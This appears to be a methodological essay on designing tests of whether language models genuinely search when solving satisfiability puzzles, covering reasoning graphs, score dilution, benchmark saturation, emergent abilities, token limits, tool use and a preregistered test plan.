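Written working is easier to examine than internal activity. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) turned the working of open models into graphs. Each point in a graph is a claim, such as the content of a cell, and each arrow is an inference from one claim to another. A program checks the claims against the puzzle. The researchers then measured how strongly the reasoning concentrates on the solution:

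efficiency = (log N − H) / (log N − log S).

N is the number of claims in the graph, S is the fewest claims needed to state the full solution, and H measures how widely the reasoning spreads over the graph. If the reasoning spreads evenly over all N claims, H equals log N and the efficiency is 0. If it spreads evenly over only S claims, the efficiency is 1.

Efficiency had almost no correlation with the number of tokens (−0.05). Longer answers mainly contained more checking of solutions the model had already found. More efficient reasoning tended to contain fewer false claims. However, this measure would penalize a correct backtracking search, because the abandoned branches contain many claims that aren't part of the solution. To recognize search, a tester would have to check whether the model abandoned each branch because of a real contradiction. The extraction of inferences would also have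 to improve, since only 75.5% of the 200 checked by hand were fully correct.

Even a perfect graph describes only the text, and a model may settle on an answer before it writes the working. R1's written backtracking is therefore correlational evidence of search. A right answer also doesn't require flawless working. One model that Pan and colleagues trained, tested on matched pairs with 11 to 15 variables, gave the right verdict 99.8% of the time, but all of its steps were valid only 86.1% of the time. Some of the invalid steps may have been harmless, and the model may still have relied on the rest of the working.

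A tester can find out more by stopping a model halfway through a formula, changing one forced value in its written working and letting it continue. If the model goes on to reason from the false value, it is using what it wrote. If it gives the same answer without correcting the value, that part of the text probably didn't matter. If it corrects the value, the result is ambiguous, because the model could have checked the step against the formula. Repeating the test with harmless changes in wording would show how much any edit affects the model's output.

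Some models may not need to write out their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A tester should therefore first switch off hidden reasoning and ask for immediate answers to formulas of increasing size. If a model finds satisfying assignments for formulas with ten variables this way but needs written working for those with 30, the extra tokens help it solve the larger ones. Changing steps in that working would then help show whether the model uses the search it describes or only the additional computation.

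## How can a test reveal a capability that easy instances hide?

Suppose two systems both solve 98% of easy instances, but one solves 90% of hard instances and the other only 10%. On a test where 5% of the instances are hard, they score 97.6% and 93.6%, so anyone who sees only those totals would think the systems are nearly equal.

### How easy items dilute a difference

If a share h of the items is hard and two systems differ by d points on those items, their totals differ by h × d. In the example, that is 5% of 80 points, or 4 points. To distinguish total scores p and q, a tester needs about

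n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

items per system. The constant 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The number of items rises steeply as hard items get rarer:

| Share of hard items | Stronger system | Weaker system | Items needed per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.9% | 97.1% | 5,900 |
| 5% | 97.6% | 93.6% | 410 |
| 20% | 96.4% | 80.4% | 60 |
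| 100% | 90% | 10% | 7 |

The formula doesn't work for very small samples, so the last row comes from Fisher's exact test.

If 5% of items are hard, a test of 410 items contains about 20 hard ones. Only those 20 provide information about the difference between the systems, and the rest add noise. The tester can keep the easy items but should score the hard ones separately. A test needs only 140 items to contain seven hard ones on average. The tester must decide which items count as hard before seeing any answers, because choosing the items that one system happened to miss would turn chance errors into an apparent difference.

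### Floors and ceilings

A test can also be too hard to show a difference between systems. Suppose one system can work through 50 cases before it runs out of tokens, and another can work through 500. Both solve formulas that need ten cases, and neither solves formulas that need 10,000. Only formulas that need between 50 and 500 cases distinguish them. A test therefore needs several levels of difficulty, including some at which the systems score well above zero and well below 100%.

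*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined how often benchmarks saturate, meaning that they stop separating the best models. For each of 60 text benchmarks, it compared the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models with the variation expected from chance. By its index, 29 of the 60 had high or very high saturation. Keeping the test items private made no clear difference, although only four of the benchmarks were private.

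They call a benchmark "saturated" only if the top models' scores cluster near the ceiling. They call it "stagnated" if those scores cluster at a low level, since noise, faulty items or a shared weakness of current models could be the cause. The index doesn't distinguish the two cases because it uses the best observed score as the ceiling, so a tester has to look at the scores themselves.

If the two systems in the example ranked first and fifth on a test of 400 items, the index would be 0.68, just below the range that Akhtar and colleagues call high saturation. Scoring only the 20 hard items would bring the index close to zero. Following their advice to add harder examples and report results by subgroup would solve the problem here.

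### Abilities that appear suddenly

A floor can also make progress look sudden. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci recount in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) that accuracy on three-digit addition was 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. This matters for safety because a dangerous ability might appear without warning.

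Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the scoring rule can produce such jumps. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer counts only when all L tokens are right, then

accuracy ≈ p^L.

A satisfying assignment for 50 variables has 50 values. If a model gets each value right 90% of the time, it gives a fully correct assignment 0.5% of the time. At 95% per value, the rate is 8%, and at 99% it is 61%. Steady improvement on individual values can therefore make the ability to solve whole formulas seem to appear suddenly.

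"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examines whether sudden jumps in ability come from how answers are scored, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy jumped with model size, but the number of wrong tokens in the same answers fell smoothly. Adding more test problems showed that even the small models were right more often than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, two all-or-nothing scoring rules accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. Image classifiers also showed a jump when a network got credit only for classifying every image in a group correctly.

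Berti and colleagues object that counting wrong tokens is a poor measure of arithmetic. For example, 4237 + 5487 is 9724, so the answer 2724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. They also point out that performance on some tasks jumps even under scoring rules that give partial credit.

Two experiments support the view that some jumps are real. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training and found that performance on two multiple-choice tests began to improve only after the training loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, fell below a certain value. The probability that the models gave to the correct choice, a measure with no all-or-nothing cutoff, showed the same turning point.

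In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers, then tested them on longer numbers than those in training. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. At many sizes, the runs split into successes and failures, with few in between. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but the most common result jumped. The split remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy.

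A single model can therefore show a real jump even though the chance of getting such a model changes smoothly with size. But the jump may not be in reasoning. In the same paper, 80 partly retrained copies of a small Qwen model also split into two groups on a multiple-choice test. One group scored near 0%, and the other scored at least 25%, the level expected from random guessing. The groups differed mainly in whether the models had learned to answer in the required format.

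Schaeffer and colleagues don't deny that real emergent abilities may exist, so the two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. A tester who sees a jump still has to check whether the scoring rule alone would produce it.

### Checking a jump on hard instances

Partial credit, the usual remedy, works badly for satisfiability because an assignment that violates one clause may be far from any solution. A better check is to predict the score on hard instances from the score on easier ones. If mistakes at each step are independent, a model that solves 90% of formulas needing ten steps should solve about 12% of those needing 200. A model reliable enough at each step to solve 60% of the long formulas should solve about 97% of the short ones. If a new model solves 60% of the long formulas but still only 90% of the short ones, fewer mistakes per step can't explain the improvement.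 The model may check its work or use a better method.

The same calculation can help interpret a sudden drop in scores. Srivastava and colleagues report in *BeyondBench* that most open models solve Tower of Hanoi with three to five disks and fail completely with six or more. A model that gets 2% of moves wrong would still solve the six-disk puzzle 28% of the time, so all-or-nothing scoring explains a steep decline but not a score of zero.

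A tester also needs enough instances to interpret a score of zero. If a model fails on all 50 hard formulas, its true success rate could still be as high as 6%. If the true rate is 0.5%, a tester needs about 600 formulas for a 95% chance of seeing even one success.

A simultaneous change in several measures is better evidence than a change in one. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) looks for breaks in several continuous measures at the same point in training. For a search test, a tester could check whether the success rate, the length of the working and the number of invalid steps all change between the same two models. Berti and colleagues describe a stricter view, held by Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, that an accuracy curve cannot establish emergence without evidence of a new mechanism inside the network.

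### Token limits

A model may fail because it ran out of tokens. *BeyondBench* leaves out any puzzle whose shortest solution wouldn't fit within the token limit, and reserves 15% of the limit for reasoning. This works for Tower of Hanoi, where writing out the moves takes most of the tokens. It does little for satisfiability, because an assignment for 50 variables is short but the search for it can fill almost any limit.

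The tester should record unfinished answers separately from wrong ones, and count the tokens directly to identify them. In Verma's test of the reasoning model Nemotron, the provider's interface flagged none of the answers as cut off, although 45 of 171 had used at least 95% of the token limit. An unfinished answer shows only that the model couldn't solve the formula within that limit, and it might solve it with a higher one.

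*SILICA* (Xu and Guan, 2026) shows how much a model's score can depend on how much reasoning it is allowed. The test describes a set of possible invented languages and gives three clues about which one is in use. The model has to answer a question if the clues settle it and abstain if they don't. Each set of clues comes with one question of each kind.

With written reasoning switched off, Qwen3-235B tried to answer about equally often whether or not the clues settled the question. With reasoning switched on, it wrote 5,427 tokens on average instead of 13, and it answered 43 percentage points more often when the clues settled the question than when they didn't. It also got every item right in 11 of 192 groups of eight, compared with none before. A tight limit on written reasoning can therefore hide an ability. The much smaller Qwen3-1.7B wrote 3,868 tokens on average, but the difference in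 how often it answered was only three points, so a generous limit doesn't create the ability.

### Several attempts

Repeated attempts help a model much as restarts help a solver. If a model has a 5% chance of solving each formula on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 92% chance of solving a given formula at least once in 50 attempts. But a 5% average can also come from a 10% chance on half of the formulas and no chance on the rest, in which case 50 attempts solve only about half of the formulas. The tester should report both the success rate for one attempt and the share of formulas solved at least once.

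Giving a model repeated attempts makes sense only if a program checks each answer. If the model gives only yes-or-no answers, five coin flips would include the right one 97% of the time. Even if it must give a satisfying assignment, guessing can work on small formulas. For a formula with ten variables and three solutions, 1,000 random assignments would include at least one solution 95% of the time. The random baseline should therefore get as many attempts as the model.

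A high score after many checked attempts shows that the model and the checker together can find solutions. That may be what matters if real users could also try many times. The score is weaker evidence of the model's own search, because part of the process of trying candidates and rejecting those that fail happens through the retries and the checker.

### Code tools

A model that can run code may write a backtracking program or call a solver. The scores that Srivastava and colleagues report for three 2025 models on the hard part of *BeyondBench* show what this does to a comparison:

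| Model | No tools | With code | With all tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.3% | 67.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.4% | 62.8% | 69.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 22.3% | 48.7% | 69.8% |

GPT-5 leads GPT-5-nano by 28 points without tools, but by only two points with all tools. Someone who saw only the scores with all tools would conclude that the models reason about equally well. The scores without tools aren't a pure measure of search either, because the hard part includes Tower of Hanoi and other tasks that have simple, fast methods.

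Xu and Guan note that a coding agent could get a perfect score on *SILICA* by having a program list every possible language. They say such a result would measure "executable access", not direct reasoning. Both kinds of test are useful, but they support different claims:

| Condition | What a high score on hard instances supports |
|---|---|
| Immediate answer, no tools | The network can solve the instances without written working |
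| Written working, one attempt, no tools | The model can carry out the search itself |
| Many attempts with a checker | The model and checker can find solutions together |
| Code tools | The model can get a search done |

The claims in the first three rows also hold only if the test has ruled out shortcuts and no faster valid method explains the score. The last row is often the most relevant for deciding what a deployed system could do. To learn whether the model itself searches, a tester has to turn the tools off and confirm from the logs that the model didn't call any.

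### Mapping the instances

A test can have the right average difficulty and still contain only one kind of hard instance. Instance space analysis, which Kate Smith-Miles and colleagues developed for testing algorithms, reveals such gaps. The tester measures many features of each instance and projects them onto a flat map, so that similar instances lie close together. The tester then marks where each algorithm succeeds, which shows its strengths and weaknesses. Empty areas show where the test needs new instances. Smith-Miles and Muñoz described the method and its software in 2023. *Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (2025), a study of language models and algorithm selection, cites applications to bin packing, course timetabling and job-shop scheduling.

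For a search test, the map could show how a language model, a CDCL solver and a local search solver perform on the same formulas. If the model succeeds in an area where both solvers perform poorly, it may be using a different method. If it fails where both solvers succeed quickly, length or layout could be the cause.

*Understanding the empirical hardness of NP-complete problems* (Leyton-Brown, Hoos, Hutter and Xu, 2014) describes a related method for predicting how long a solver will take. A program computes features of a formula that are quick to calculate, such as its clause density and statistics about which variables share clauses, and a regression model learns to predict running time from them.

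A tester can apply the same idea to a language model's successes and failures by fitting two regressions. The first would predict success from length, density and other surface features, and the second would also use the median number of solver conflicts. If the second predicts success on new formulas no better than the first, the conflict count adds no information about which formulas are hard for this model. This would extend Verma's comparison of two families to differences between individual formulas.

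### The surface-feature baseline

A tester can measure how well a shortcut could perform by training a classifier on surface features alone, such as length, density, the balance of signs and short sequences of characters. The tester trains it on thousands of formulas from the same generator as the test, then has it classify new ones. If it does better than chance, the surface features contain information about the answer.

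Xu and Guan rejected two versions of *SILICA* because of such leaks. In the first version, a simple rule that ignored the content of the clues chose correctly between answering and abstaining 93.05% of the time. The second version removed that cue, but the number of languages compatible with the clues now predicted every answer. In the final version, this number is always 16, and each set of clues appears with both an answerable and an unanswerable question. All their shortcut classifiers scored exactly 50% on this version.

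As a control, a program that solves the items from the prompt alone got all 12,288 right, which confirms that the prompt contains everything a model needs. A classifier that scores 50% rules out only the shortcuts it could have learned, so the tester should try several kinds of classifier.

### A complete test, step by step

The following test asks whether a language model can search for itself, without tools. It reuses the formulas built from k free backdoor variables, parity definitions and random clauses, and changes their length, density and backdoor size separately:

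| Version | Variables | Clauses | Density | Backdoor size | Cases to try, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50 | 213 | 4.26 | 4 | 16 |
| More search | 50 | 213 | 4.26 | 8 | 256 |
| Longer | 75 | 320 | 4.27 | 4 | 16 |
| Denser | 50 | 223 | 4.46 | 4 | 16 |

1. **Build matched pairs.** The tester generates an unsatisfiable formula and looks for an assignment that obeys all the parity definitions and violates exactly one of the random clauses. Flipping the sign of one literal in that clause gives a satisfiable twin. If no such assignment exists, the tester discards the formula and generates another.

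2. **Confirm the labels.** A SAT solver and a separate program that tries all 2^k values of the free variables have to agree on every formula. The tester also checks for smaller backdoors and measures the work of several solvers, to confirm that the "more search" version really takes more.

3. **Look for leaks.** The surface classifier judges 1,000 new pairs. With that many, chance alone should keep its accuracy between about 48% and 52%. If it scores higher, the tester fixes the generator before testing any language model.

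4. **Run the baselines.** A program that guesses the free variables once and works out the rest solves a satisfiable formula with one solution 1 time in 16 when k = 4, and 1 time in 256 when k = 8. With ten attempts, those rates rise to 48% and 4%. A plain search that stops after 16 complete cases solves every baseline formula but only about 6% of the satisfiable ones with k = 8. This is the pattern to expect from a system that searches with a small budget.

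5. **Calibrate on models.** The tester runs a pilot with 20 pairs at each backdoor size from 2 to 10, using formulas that won't appear in the final test. The sizes 4 and 8 in the table are only a starting point. The larger size should be one where the model solves between 20% and 80% of the pairs, because a floor or ceiling would hide any effect.

6. **Scramble each pair.** Every formula appears in three versions with renamed variables and shuffled clauses. The tester averages the three results and counts the pair once. Xu and Guan follow the same principle by basing their error estimates on 192 underlying templates, not on 12,288 separate items.

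7. **Require certificates.** A pair counts only if the model gives a valid assignment for the satisfiable formula and answers "unsatisfiable" for its twin. If the tester also asks for proofs, valid ones get a separate score.

With 100 pairs in each version, the test has about an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference between two versions. That requires 2,400 answers from each model. The tester runs everything with one token limit, then repeats the baseline and "more search" versions with twice the limit. The tester scores runs with code tools separately.

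The last part of the plan is a decision rule, written down before the first answer comes in. For example:

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| At least 30% on "more search", significantly less than on "longer", with a clear gain from the higher token limit | Good evidence of search with a limited budget |
| "Longer" and "more search" both well below the baseline, by similar amounts | Length may be the main difficulty |
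| Above 90% on all versions | The formulas are too easy, so increase k |
| Many correct verdicts but few valid assignments | The verdicts may come from guessing or an unknown cue |
| Below 20% on the baseline | The test is too hard to show anything about search |

Any other result counts as inconclusive. The thresholds are a matter of judgment, but setting them in advance prevents the tester from choosing ones that fit the results.

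The rule in Verma's experiment required a gap of at least 20 points between ladders and expanders in at least two of the three models, and a negative correlation between accuracy and solver conflicts. Verma's final analysis departed from the plan in two ways, one of which was to check only the sign of the correlation and not its significance. Verma disclosed both changes, and neither could have made the results support the hypothesis, because the correlation had the wrong sign.

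The plan also has to cover answers that a program can't read. Xu and Guan named in advance three models whose results they would use to judge whether *SILICA* was hard enough. One of them, Phi-3.5, produced almost no usable answers because of how it marks the end of its turn, so they reported it as impossible to evaluate instead of counting its failures as evidence that the test was hard. A short trial run of the answer format would catch most such problems.

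Akhtar and colleagues recommend deciding in advance when to revise or retire a benchmark. For example, the tester could plan to raise the backdoor size from 8 to 12 once the best models solve more than 90% of the "more search" pairs.
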